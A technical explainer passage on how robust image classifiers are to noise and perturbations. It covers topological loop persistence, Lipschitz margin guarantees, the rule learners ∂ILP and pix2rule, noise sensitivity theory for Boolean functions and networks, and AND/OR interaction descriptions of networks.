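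A more stable feature does not depend on a single brightness threshold. As Khilar explains, a threshold that is too low merges the strokes into a blob, and one that is too high breaks them into dots. The program therefore tries every threshold from 0 to 1 and records the range over which each loop exists. The length of this range is the loop's persistence. For example, if the faintest pixel needed to close a loop has a brightness of 0.6 and the darkest pixel inside has a brightness of 0.05, the loop exists for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.6, so its persistence is 0.55.

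*Computational and applied topology, tutorial* (2018) explains a stability theorem by Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer that limits how much this feature can change. If no pixel's brightness changes by more than ε, neither end of the range moves by more than ε, so the persistence changes by at most 2ε. Only loops with a persistence of 2ε or less can appear or vanish.

The theorem covers small changes to many pixels, but not a large change to one. For example, turning a single pixel of a thin loop completely black is a tiny change under ℓ0 but a large one under ℓ∞, and it still reduces the loop's persistence to zero.

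### How large a margin a predicate needs

Suppose a predicate is true when a score *s*(*x*) is above a threshold *t*. The margin is the distance |*s*(*x*) − *t*|. Suppose also that the score never changes by more than *L* per unit of distance:

|*s*(*x* + δ) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *L*‖δ‖ for every image *x* and perturbation δ.

The score's Lipschitz constant is the smallest *L* such that a perturbation of any size ε moves the score by at most *L*ε. The perturbation therefore cannot flip the predicate if the margin is greater than *L*ε. With *L* = 2 and ε = 0.1, a margin of more than 0.2 is enough.

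Loop persistence has *L* = 2 under ℓ∞. A rule can separate 8s from 3s by using the persistence of the second most persistent loop as the score (zero if there is no second loop), with a threshold of 0.3. An 8 whose weaker loop has a persistence of 0.55 has a margin of 0.25, and a clean 3 has a margin of 0.3. An ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2, so it cannot change the answer for either image. The plain loop count has no such guarantee, because an arbitrarily small change in brightness can change it by 1, so no finite *L* is large enough.

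The guarantee extends to rules that combine predicates. Dividing each predicate's margin by its *L* gives a radius within which the predicate cannot flip. An AND that is true stays true within the smallest of these radii, because every predicate in it must hold. An AND that is false stays false within the largest radius among its false predicates, because one false predicate is enough to make it false. For images that satisfy the longer rule, adding a condition to an AND can therefore reduce the guaranteed radius but never increase it.

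#### The same guarantee for networks

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks that offer this kind of guarantee. If the network's whole list of class scores moves by at most *L* per unit of ℓ2 distance, the answer cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · *L*).

The √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the leading score while raising the runner-up. If each changes by *a*, the list of scores moves by √2 · *a* in ℓ2 distance and the lead shrinks by 2*a*, which is √2 times as much. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses the same formula and trains networks to enlarge the region in which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

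The formula is little use for an ordinary network, because *L* is unknown and the easy estimate is far too high. With the estimate of about 790,000 given earlier for AlexNet, a lead of 10 guarantees a tolerance of only about 0.000009. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building the network from layers that each have an *L* of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1, and training it to produce large leads. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) adds that no better general guarantee is possible if *L* is all that is known about the scores.

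These guarantees, like the proof for the digit network that missed label-changing edits, concern stability, not correctness. Brau and colleagues stress that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the formula proves only that it stays wrong for all similar images. A predicate with a wide margin has the same limitation.

### Very close images cannot have wide margins

The bound also works in reverse. Suppose two images are ε apart and have different correct labels, and a predicate must separate them with a margin of *m* on each side. One score is then at least *t* + *m* and the other at most *t* − *m*, so they differ by at least 2*m*. But they can differ by at most *L*ε. Therefore

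*L* ≥ 2*m*/ε.

Two pictures of a thin ring may differ only in one pixel, with a brightness of 0.51 in one and 0.49 in the other. They are 0.02 apart, so a score with *L* = 2 can separate them with a margin of at most 0.02 on each side. This hardly matters for an 8, because both pictures show the same digit. But when a program inspects circuit boards for broken tracks, a faint gap may determine the label, and a score stable enough to ignore noise of 0.1 cannot reliably detect it.

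A score with margin *m* is guaranteed to ignore all noise up to size *a* if *L* is less than *m*/*a*. It can separate two images at distance ε only if *L* is at least 2*m*/ε. Both conditions can hold only if the images are more than twice as far apart as the largest noise (ε > 2*a*). This is essentially the *r*-separation of Yang and colleagues. Their closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart, so any *L* between about 9.4*m* and 32*m* would meet both conditions at the usual noise limit of 0.031.

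The derivation does not depend on how the score is computed, so the bound applies to both a network's scores and hand-written features. It also applies to abstract features. If two images with different labels are less than 2*a* apart, the image halfway between them is within *a* of both, and a classifier whose labels never change under noise of size up to *a* would have to give that image two labels.

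A well-chosen feature can respond much more to one kind of change than to another. The loop score can handle both the grainy 3 and the 3 that a few strokes turn into an 8, which no single ℓ2 limit could. If the original 3 is purely black and white, the stronger grain changes each pixel by 0.2, raising the score from 0 to at most 0.4, while the strokes raise it to 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in both cases.

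The threshold is still a compromise. If an editor turns a 3 into an 8 by fading the old strokes and adding new ones with a brightness of 0.4, as in the hand edits, the loops have a persistence of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would miss this 8, while a threshold of 0.3 would detect it but would no longer guarantee the right answer under the stronger grain.

### General rules and exceptions

The limited information in a few features also helps a rule generalise. Every image with the same features gets the same label, so one labelled example can settle the label for a whole group. Four true-or-false predicates produce 16 groups, so 16 correctly labelled images, one from each group, are enough to fix the rule for every possible image. The rule is then right even about images that look nothing like the examples, provided that all the images in each group have the same correct label. If a group contains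 images with different correct labels, the rule mislabels every image whose correct label differs from that of the group's example.

Suppose a rule based on loops calls one particular 5 a 3. There are three ways to repair it:

- Change the label of the whole group. The 5 is now right, but every 3 without loops is wrong.
- Add a feature that separates 5s from 3s, such as the number of pieces in the sweep. This corrects other 5s too.
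- Add an exception, "if the image is exactly this one, answer 5". This corrects one image only. If a single pixel changes by one brightness step, the exception no longer applies and the error returns.

An exception is a new predicate that is true of a single image. With enough exceptions, a rule can fit any training set in which identical images have the same label, but the exceptions don't help it classify new images. A broader exception could cover every image within a distance *r* of the original, so that a little noise doesn't change the result. However, the rule would then be comparing pixels again, and *r* must be small enough to exclude any image with a different correct label.

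### Learning rules with ∂ILP

People wrote the rules discussed so far by hand. Inductive logic programming (ILP) finds rules automatically from facts and examples. For instance, an ILP system can learn which numbers are even from facts about which number follows which and examples of even and odd numbers. It might find that zero is even and that any number two greater than an even number is even. ILP systems favour a few general rules over a long list of special cases.

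Traditional ILP has two weaknesses. It must fit every example, so one wrong label can prevent it from finding the intended rule, and it needs facts that are definitely true or false, so it cannot start from pixels. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, address both with ∂ILP, a version that learns by small adjustments, as a network does:

1. Generate all the candidate rules that fit a template supplied by the user.
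2. Give each candidate a weight, and turn the weights into probabilities.
3. Apply the weighted rules to the facts repeatedly, which gives each conclusion a truth value between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the conclusions with the labels, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

After training, the rules with most of the weight form a program that people can often read. Candidate rules cannot mention particular objects or numbers, so ∂ILP cannot learn an exception for a single example.

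∂ILP found a correct program for all 20 tasks that did not involve images, such as deriving family relationships, while Metagol, a traditional ILP system, did so for 17. But across 200 random starting points per task, ∂ILP succeeded every time on only 11 tasks, and just 10% of the time on a rule for multiples of three. Evans and Grefenstette argue that this is a minor problem, because the loss on the training data shows which attempts have worked.

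#### Comparing two handwritten digits

To apply ∂ILP to images, they first trained a convolutional network to read MNIST digits and then froze its weights. The network's probabilities became the truth values of facts such as "the left image shows a 2". In one task, the label indicated whether the left digit was smaller than the right one. Among the programs that ∂ILP found was this definition:

- *X* is less than *Y* if *Y* comes directly after *X*.
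- *X* is less than *Y* if *X* is less than some *Z*, and *Z* is less than *Y*.

The researchers then removed certain pairs of digits from the training data. If (2, 4) was removed, for example, no training example showed a 2 beside a 4. ∂ILP still performed well with 70% of the pairs missing. An ordinary network given the same digit scores did worse as more pairs were removed. Its error rose above 0.40 with 90% missing, according to a graph in a 2018 blog post by Evans and Grefenstette, also called *Learning explanatory rules from noisy data*. They distinguish visual generalisation, to new pictures of familiar pairs, from symbolic generalisation, to pairs that never occurred in training.

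The comparison favours ∂ILP because it received the order of the digits as facts, along with a suitable template, while the ordinary network had to learn the order from examples. The result shows how well a rule can generalise once it has the right features, but not that a system can discover those features and the rule together.

A further experiment did part of this by letting ∂ILP learn how to turn the digit network's last hidden layer into symbols. When the task was only to recognise zeros, the system gave zeros a clear symbol and all other digits a blurred mixture. A 3 and an 8 then come close to a feature collision. This is harmless here because both are labelled "not zero", but the same features would be useless for telling a 3 from an 8.

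### Learning features and rules together with pix2rule

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, trained an entire system at once, from pixels to logic. Their method uses a network layer that behaves like AND or OR. Inputs and outputs range from −1 for false to +1 for true, and the layer computes

*y* = tanh(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + β), where β = *d* · (max |*w*ᵢ| − Σ |*w*ᵢ|).

The function tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. The setting *d* starts near 0 and gradually moves to 1 for AND or −1 for OR. With two inputs and weights of 6, the AND setting gives β = −6. Two true inputs then give a total of 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which counts as true. If one input is false, the total is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which counts as false. A negative weight stands for NOT, and a weight of zero means the rule ignores that input.

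The margin bound applies here too. If both inputs are 0.9 rather than 1, the total is 4.8. Lowering both inputs by a given amount lowers the total by 12 times that amount, so *L* = 12 under ℓ∞. The answer therefore stays true as long as each input changes by less than 4.8/12 = 0.4.

After training, the program removes weights that make almost no difference to performance, rounds the others to 6 or −6, and then removes any that have become unnecessary. The remaining weights form an exact logical rule. With enough ANDs, a layer of ANDs followed by an OR can express any table of predicate values.

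The first test used symbolic data rather than images. The system had to learn which patterns of labelled points and arrows made a diagram positive. On the hardest version, where the target rules had about 51 conditions on average, the extracted rules had a median accuracy of 99%. FastLAS, a traditional rule learner, solved the easiest version but had not finished the middle one after 16 hours.

For the image test, Cingillioglu and Russo used pictures of small coloured shapes in a grid, with labels that depended on how the shapes matched. A convolutional network processed nine patches of the picture, further layers selected objects and computed relations between them, and the logic layers produced the label. The model was trained on five-block shapes. The table gives median accuracy on new six-block shapes, before and after the conversion into exact rules. Guessing would give about 50%.

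| Task | Before, 1,000 training images | Exact rules, 1,000 | Before, 5,000 training images | Exact rules, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same (two objects) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Between (three objects) | 100% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Occurs (four objects) | 99% | 79% | 99% | 96% |
| XOccurs (four objects) | 98% | 51% | 96% | 51% |

The trained system generalised well to the new shapes, but converting it to exact rules sometimes destroyed what it had learned. On XOccurs, the rules did no better than guessing. PrediNet, a network designed for relations that has no logic layers, also did well on the first three tasks. It reached only 58% on XOccurs with 1,000 training images but 95% with 5,000, so the logic layers helped mainly when data were scarce. The good results on Same are consistent with the failures on same-different tasks described earlier, because these shapes occupy fixed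 grid cells and the network doesn't have to find them in a large picture.

The extracted rules are also hard to interpret, even though their logic is explicit. One rule for Between was 97% accurate and consisted of eight conditions on numbered relations. The researchers examined the most important relation and found no connection with shape, colour or position. Because nobody knows what the features mean, it is hard to predict which small changes to a picture would alter them.

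### Wrong labels are not altered pixels

Both systems tolerate some noise, but neither set of results measures tolerance of altered test images. Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled a share of the training data in six symbolic tasks by swapping positive and negative examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, the average squared error on test data was 0.000 in four tasks, 0.005 in the fifth and 0.065 in the sixth, although they describe five of the six results as perfect. With 20% wrong, the error ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

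This tolerance comes from the limited choice of rules. Suppose a system is learning to recognise even numbers from eleven examples, one of which has the wrong label. The correct rule fits the other ten, and if the system cannot write exceptions, it may have no rule that fits all eleven. Minimising the loss therefore still leads to the correct rule, and the wrong label has no effect after training.

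Cingillioglu and Russo tested a different kind of noise: they randomly flipped the truth values that describe the diagrams in the training set. With 15% of the values flipped, the extracted rules were at least 99% accurate at every level of difficulty. With 30% flipped, accuracy was 84%, 99% and 74% on the easy, medium and hard versions, in the best of five runs. This test comes closer to errors in features, but the flips were random and happened during training. For the image tasks, they added faint random noise to the training pictures, which is a standard way to improve learning. The accuracies in the table measure generalisation to new shapes, not resistance to pixel noise.

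Altered pixels in a test image cause a different problem, because they change the features after the rule is fixed. Suppose ∂ILP has learned the less-than rule perfectly and receives a 3 and a 5. If a perturbation makes the frozen network classify the 3 as an 8, the system applies the rule correctly to 8 and 5 and wrongly answers that the first digit is not less than the second. If the network classifies the 3 as a 4 instead, the answer is still right, because 4 is also less than 5.

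## Noise sensitivity of rules and networks in theory

When a perturbation makes some of a rule's features wrong, whether the label changes depends on the rule. Noise sensitivity measures how likely the label is to change when the errors are random. It applies to any function whose inputs and output are true or false, including rules over predicates, classifiers of black-and-white images and simplified networks.

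### Three rules under the same noise

Suppose a function has *n* independent inputs, each equally likely to be true or false. Each input then flips independently with a small probability ε. The function's noise sensitivity at ε is the probability that its output changes. The table compares three rules at ε = 0.05 with a rule that copies one input.

| Rule | True when | Probability of a change | At ε = 0.05 |
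|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten inputs | An odd number are true | (1 − (1 − 2ε)¹⁰) / 2 | 0.33 |
| Majority of very many inputs | More than half are true | arccos(1 − 2ε) / π | 0.14 |
| AND of ten inputs | All ten are true | 2 · (1/2)¹⁰ · (1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰) | 0.0008 |
| Copy of one input | That input is true | ε | 0.05 |

Each flipped input reverses a parity, so the answer changes when the number of flips is odd. If each input scores +1 when it stays the same and −1 when it flips, the average score is 1 − 2ε = 0.9, and the product of ten independent scores averages 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That product is +1 for an even number of flips and −1 for an odd number, so the probability of a change is (1 − 0.35)/2.

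A flip changes the result of a majority vote only when the vote is close. With very many inputs, the margins before and after the noise follow bell curves with a correlation of 1 − 2ε. The limiting formula in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) is the probability that the two margins have opposite signs.

For the AND to change from true to false, all ten inputs must start out true (probability 1/1,024) and at least one must flip (probability 0.40). The product is about 0.0004. A change from false to true is equally likely, so the AND changes with a total probability of about 0.0008.

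The AND appears by far the most robust of these rules only because it is almost always false. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, 1,023 make it false, and nearly all of those remain false after the noise. When all ten inputs start out true, the answer changes with probability 0.40, a higher probability than for parity. For parity and majority, the probability of a change is the same whether the answer was initially true or false.

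The larger figure applies to a rule that defines a class by ten conditions, because pictures of that class meet all ten. Richards and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system uses eleven concepts. If a network read each concept correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eleven right for only 57% of images, and a rule that required an exact match would fail on the other 43%.

A more error-tolerant rule could return the class whose list of concepts differs least from the network's predictions. If any two classes differ in at least three concepts, a single wrong prediction cannot change the answer, and at least 90% of images get the right label. Real errors can be harder to correct, because fog or blur can affect several concepts at once.

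### Families of functions

Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm introduced the theory in 1999, in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*. It concerns families of functions with more and more inputs. Write *x* for a random input and *x*′ for the same input after the noise. The two central definitions, as given by Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, are these:

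- A family is noise stable if a small enough ε makes the probability of a change as small as desired, for every *n* at once: sup P(*fₙ*(*x*) ≠ *fₙ*(*x*′)) → 0 as ε → 0, where sup is the highest value over all *n*.
- A family is noise sensitive if, for every fixed ε above zero, Cov(*fₙ*(*x*), *fₙ*(*x*′)) → 0 as *n* grows. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the old answer helps to predict the new one.

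Majority is noise stable, even if some votes count more than others, but the parity of all *n* inputs is noise sensitive. With 100 inputs and 5% noise, the parity changes with a probability of more than 0.4999, which is almost the same as a coin toss.

The AND of all *n* inputs meets the definitions of both noise stability and noise sensitivity. It is stable because its answer almost never changes, and sensitive because an answer that is nearly always "false" has almost no covariance with anything. *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* (2021) uses a definition that suits such functions better because it accounts for how rarely they are true. An AND that is true stays true with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows, so a long AND is noise sensitive under this definition.

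Parities also explain what makes other functions sensitive. If we write true and false as +1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of parities over groups of inputs. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* uses the formula

stability = Σ (1 − 2ε)^|*S*| · *w*(*S*)²,

where *S* runs over all groups of inputs, |*S*| is the size of the group and *w*(*S*) its weight. At 5% noise, a group of two retains 81% of its contribution and a group of twenty only 12%. A function is therefore sensitive if most of its weight lies on large groups.

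The same work proves that majority is close to the most stable function among those that are true half the time and in which no single input has much influence. At 5% noise, any such function changes its answer at least about 14% of the time. A rule can do better only by relying heavily on a few inputs, as a rule that copies one input does. Abstract features make this possible, as long as they are reliable. A single feature that flips 20% of the time is less stable than a majority vote over thousands of pixels that each flip 5% of the time.

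#### Repeated votes

Majority votes can become sensitive to noise when they are repeated in layers. Suppose we divide the inputs into groups of three, take the majority in each group, and repeat the process on the results until one answer remains. If the correlation between old and new values is *c* at one level, it is (3*c* + *c*³)/4 at the next. At 5% noise, 7% of the votes change in the first round, 10% in the second, and 42% in the tenth.

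An input's influence is the probability that flipping it alone changes the output. *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* reports a theorem that Benjamini and colleagues proved for families of functions that are neither almost always true nor almost always false, and in which making an input true never makes the output false. Such a family is noise sensitive if and only if the sum of the squared influences tends to zero.

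In the repeated vote, changing an input changes its group's result only if the other two disagree, which happens half the time. After *t* rounds its influence is (1/2)^*t*, and there are 3^*t* inputs, so the sum of squared influences is (3/4)^*t*, which tends to zero. In a single vote among all *n* inputs, each has an influence of about √(2/(π*n*)), so the sum stays near 2/π, or about 0.64.

### Networks with random weights

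Jonasson and colleagues applied these definitions to a simplified network. Its inputs are +1 or −1, and every layer has *n* units. Each unit outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The weights are drawn independently from a bell curve, much like those of a network before training. A final function turns the last layer's outputs into a single answer.

If a share *v* of a layer's inputs has changed, each unit's output changes with probability

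*g*(*v*) = (2/π) · arctan √(*v*/(1 − *v*)).

For *v* = 0.05 this is 0.14, the same as for a majority vote, because each unit takes a weighted vote. So 14% of the next layer's inputs have changed. The table shows how the changes spread through a wide network and through repeated votes of three.

| Layers | Changed units, random weights | Changed units, votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 5% | 5% |
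| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 43% | 23% |
| 10 | 49% | 42% |

Jonasson and colleagues prove that the network is noise stable if its depth stays below a fixed limit as *n* grows, provided the final function is stable too. If the depth grows without limit, the network is almost certainly noise sensitive.

Stability is a weak guarantee here because each layer increases a very small *v* to roughly its square root. Fewer than 5% of the units in the third layer will change only if no more than about 2 in 100 million inputs flip. With 3,072 inputs per image, that is less than one flipped input per 10,000 images.

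If the deep network's final function reverses its answer whenever all its inputs reverse, the network has a probability of about one half of giving different answers to any two inputs that are neither identical nor exact opposites. This holds for any distribution of inputs, including real handwritten digits, even if the two inputs differ in a single pixel. Such a network would give unrelated labels to two nearly identical pictures of a 3, so training must remove this kind of sensitivity from any network that classifies digits well.

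#### When units have similar weights

Training makes weights depend on one another. Jonasson and colleagues imitated this by setting a correlation of ρ between the weights that different units in a layer give to the same input. If ρ approaches 1 fast enough as the layers get wider, the network becomes noise stable again, under mild conditions on its final function or depth. Nearly all units in a layer then compute almost the same weighted sum, so their outputs usually either all change or all stay the same, and small differences disappear within a few layers. If ρ approaches 1 more slowly, a sufficiently deep network remains noise sensitive.

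The theorem on stability requires ρ to be above 1 − log log *n* / (18 log *n*), which is about 0.986 for a layer of 3,072 units. The theorem on sensitivity requires ρ to be below 1 − 4(log log *n*)³ / log *n*. For layers of more than about ten units, that limit is negative until *n* is a number with about 700 digits, so the theorem covers no positive correlation in a network that anyone could build. Jonasson and colleagues note that many of their bounds are far from the best possible. (Their closing discussion also gives different rates from those in the theorems.)

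#### Overlapping windows

Their convolutional model takes a single row of black or white pixels. Each unit outputs the majority value in a window of three neighbouring units in the layer below. The stride is the number of places the window moves from one unit to the next. Neighbouring windows share two units at a stride of 1, one at a stride of 2, and none at a stride of 3, which gives the repeated vote described above.

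The network is noise stable with a stride of 1 and noise sensitive with any larger stride. The stride-1 network is stable because two equal neighbours always stay equal. Each has the other in its window, and together they form a majority of the window's three units. The network's final answer is the value of the equal pair nearest to the centre of the row. At 5% noise, this answer changes at most 17% of the time, however deep the network is.

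This stability comes with excessive invariance. In three-quarters of random rows, the centre pixel matches at least one neighbour, and it then determines the answer regardless of the rest of the row. A second version avoids this by joining the ends of the row into a circle and taking a majority vote of the whole last layer. This version is also noise stable with a stride of 1.

For a stride of 2, the proof uses a procedure that reads pixels one at a time in random order and skips any that can no longer affect the answer. As the network gets deeper, the probability that the procedure reads any particular pixel tends to zero, and a known theorem implies that the function is then noise sensitive. The proof guarantees that this probability halves only after about 37 trillion layers, although it may actually fall much faster. For comparison, nine layers are enough to cover a row of 1,023 pixels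 at this stride.

Jonasson and colleagues acknowledge that their model is far from practical networks. They call the work mainly a contribution to the theory of true-or-false functions, inspired by neural networks. The networks are untrained, the inputs are not graded brightnesses, and the units output only a sign, with no added constant. The convolutional results also assume that neighbouring pixels are independent, whereas in photographs they are usually similar. The results do not cover worst-case perturbations, because the noise does not depend on the weights. The arithmetic shows how depth can amplify random errors, but it cannot be used to predict whether a trained ResNet with a stride of 2 is more sensitive than one with a stride of 1.

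### Why transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions

Experiments with trained networks often use a simpler measure, average sensitivity. This is how many of the *n* possible single-bit flips change the output, averaged over all inputs. It is 10 for the parity of ten bits, 1 for a function that copies one bit, and about 0.02 for the AND of ten bits.

A function's noise sensitivity, the probability that noise changes its output, is at most the noise rate ε times its average sensitivity. At 5% noise, this limit is 0.5 for the parity of ten inputs, and the true value is 0.33. A network with a 2% error rate on clean inputs and an average sensitivity of 1 makes errors on at most 7% of inputs when 5% of the values flip.

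Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. A transformer processes all parts of its input together and uses attention to combine them. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one value at a time and updates an internal memory. The researchers first measured the functions computed by untrained networks with random weights, mostly on strings of 20 true-or-false values.

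When the weights covered a wide range, the transformers were much more likely than the LSTMs to compute a function of very low sensitivity. With the smaller random weights normally used to start training, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. For comparison, a function chosen at random from all possible functions changes its output for about half of all single flips.

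Next they trained both kinds of network on 1,000 randomly labelled strings of 40 values until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but ended much lower in the transformers. Random labels contain no rule, so this difference comes from the networks and how they learn.

Bhattamishra and colleagues explain the result by how common low-sensitivity functions are. Many functions fit the same training data, and earlier work suggests that training finds each of them about as often as picking weights at random until they fit the data would. If most settings of a transformer's weights give low-sensitivity functions, training will usually find one of those.

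This tendency helps when the correct rule has low sensitivity. Transformers generalised almost perfectly on ten rules that depend on only a few inputs, even though 10% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and generalised badly. The tendency hurts when every input matters, as with the parity of all inputs, which earlier studies found transformers struggle to learn and on which LSTMs do better. A network with this tendency is less likely to be too sensitive, but more likely to miss a single change that should alter the answer.

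#### Learning from noisy inputs

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, put the noise in the inputs instead of the labels. They calculated each label from a clean string, flipped some of the string's values at random, and trained the networks on the altered strings. They then used clean strings to test whether the networks had learned the original rule.

Transformers did well on some standard rules. The researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs, with various settings, to find the majority of 5 particular inputs out of 20 or 40. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM. Both often failed to learn the parity of 4 inputs out of 20, but only transformers ever learned it from noisy inputs.

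On randomly chosen rules that depend on a few inputs, transformers predicted the labels of noisy strings almost as well as possible but usually failed the test on clean strings. Peters and colleagues explain that the best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler than the correct one. Parity and the majority of an odd number of inputs, where the transformers succeeded, are exceptions because the correct rule is also the best one for noisy inputs.

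The AND of ten inputs shows how the two can differ. Suppose each input has a 10% chance of flipping after the label has been calculated. If all ten inputs are true in the noisy string, the probability that they were all true in the clean string is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the label is probably "false". The best prediction is therefore "false" for every noisy string. A network that learns this makes as few errors as possible on the noisy training data, but on clean data it mislabels every string that should be "true".

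Random noise in training can therefore cause excessive invariance even when all the labels are right. A preference for simple functions makes this more likely, because it further favours a simpler rule over the correct one. LSTMs also failed to learn from noisy inputs, so weakening this preference is not enough.

#### A proof for very long inputs

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that average sensitivity is too crude to explain what transformers can learn. They count the inputs that have zero sensitivity, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. They prove that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many of these, at least

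*N*^((*D* − 1)/(2*L*) − 5),

where *N* is the length of the input, *D* the width of the network and *L* its number of layers.

Parity has no inputs of zero sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes its answer. A rule that copies the first bit has none either, since flipping that bit always changes the answer, although its average sensitivity is only 1. Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers cannot learn these rules, or the parity of a few fixed bits, for arbitrarily long inputs. Majority has a huge number of zero-sensitivity inputs, because the vote is usually not close enough for one flip to change the result. The proof does not rule out learning majority, and transformers learned it reliably in their experiments.

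"Learn" here means that a single setting of the weights gives the right answer for inputs of every length, always with at least a fixed margin. Transformers can do well on shorter inputs without meeting this standard, as the successes of Peters and colleagues with the parity of 4 inputs out of 20 show.

The formula cannot apply to such short inputs. For a transformer with two layers and a width of 256, the exponent is 58.75, and when *N* is below about 530, the formula gives more zero-sensitivity inputs than there are possible inputs. A 28 by 28 image exceeds that length, with 784 pixels, but the proof doesn't establish that the result holds for images of that size.

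The theory also gives a poor prediction for a setting used in practice. Transformers rescale the output of each layer by dividing by a measure of its spread, and designers usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this constant, the only rules a transformer can compute for arbitrarily long inputs are those that always give the same answer. That excludes even majority, which transformers learn in practice. A classifier for images of one fixed size does not have to handle arbitrarily long inputs.

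Peters and colleagues cite Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) as evidence that transformers trained on clean data learn functions that resist random noise at test time. However, the comparisons described here use strings and text, whereas pixels are numerous, graded and closely related to their neighbours. The finding that a transformer is less sensitive than an LSTM on 20 true-or-false values is therefore no reason to expect a vision transformer to tolerate more noise than a convolutional network.

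### Describing a network with AND and OR rules

A network computes its answer from weighted sums, but a list of logical rules can also describe its behaviour on partly hidden images. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, divide an image into patches and mask some of them by replacing them with a neutral value. An AND rule adds a number to the network's score if all the patches in a certain set are visible, and an OR rule adds a number if at least one of them is.

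Suppose a picture of a dog has two patches, the snout and an ear. The network's score for "dog" is 0 when both are masked, 1 when only the snout is visible, 2 when only the ear is visible and 5 when both are visible. Together, the patches add 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and this excess is the strength of the AND rule for the pair. This gives list A: add 1 for the snout, 2 for the ear and 2 if both are visible.

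The answer is not unique. List B uses different rules, which add 1 for the ear, 3 if both patches are visible and 1 if at least one is.

| Visible patches | Network's score | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ear | 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| Both | 5 | 1 + 2 + 2 | 1 + 3 + 1 |

Ren and colleagues choose the list of rules whose strengths, ignoring minus signs, have the smallest total. Here both lists have three rules and a total of 5, the minimum, so the criterion allows either. Only list A has a rule for the snout alone.

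An image with *n* patches has 2ⁿ masked copies, and Ren and colleagues cite a proof that some list of rules always matches the network's score on every copy. This follows from algebra alone, because there is one AND rule available for every set of patches. The match would be just as exact for a network with random weights or for randomly chosen scores, so it is no evidence that the network works by such rules.

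The claim that a few rules are enough is more substantial. Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of AND rules stronger than a given threshold grows roughly as *n*², which is far smaller than 2ⁿ when *n* is large. The theorem has three conditions:

- The network has no rules that involve very many patches.
- Its average confidence falls steadily as more patches are masked.
- The fall is not too fast.

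The first condition assumes part of what a sceptic would want proved. The researchers also used only ten randomly chosen patches in their image experiments, which gives 1,024 masked copies. With ten patches, *n*² is 100, before multiplying by a constant that the summary of the theorem does not give.

#### Rule size, generalisation and noise

The size of a rule is the number of patches it involves. Ren and colleagues report the same pattern in AlexNet, VGG (a family of convolutional networks) and other networks. Before training, medium-sized rules dominate. Early in training these fade, leaving mostly small rules. Later the network learns larger and larger rules, and this second phase begins at about the time the loss on test images starts to rise above the loss on training images.

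Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose that most rules that generalise are small and most that don't are medium-sized. To measure generalisation, they find each rule's average strength on the training images and on the test images, then divide the sum of each rule's smaller value by the sum of each rule's larger value. If one rule has strengths of 3 and 2, and another has 1 and 2, the result is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A result of 1 means the rules are equally strong on both sets.

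They describe the medium-sized rules as similar to noise, and the arithmetic supports this. Ten patches form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so even meaningless variation in the scores produces mostly medium-sized rules. Larger rules also combine more scores. A one-patch rule is the difference between two scores, while a ten-patch rule combines 1,024. If each score contains an independent random error, the error in the ten-patch rule is about 23 times as large.

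Small AND rules also tolerate masking better than large ones. If each patch disappears independently with a probability of 5%, an AND rule for one patch still holds 95% of the time, one for five patches 77% and one for ten patches 60%. An OR rule becomes more robust as it gets larger, because it fails only if all its patches disappear.

The main evidence that rule size predicts generalisation is that larger rules appear as the gap between training and test loss opens, but a network changes in many other ways during that phase. Cheng and colleagues tested the link more directly by altering a well-trained network to give it features that do not generalise and examining which new rules appeared. They report that these were again mostly of medium size. Both works come from the same research group, which also produced most of the evidence they cite for the theory.

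#### Masked patches and small pixel changes

Ren and colleagues criticise older methods that explain a network by building a simpler model with similar outputs, because two models can give the same outputs but reach them in different ways. The same objection applies to a list of AND and OR rules. Ren and colleagues reply that their rules are few, tend to recur in other images and consistently favour a particular class. These are good reasons to treat the rules as a compact description of how the network responds to masking.

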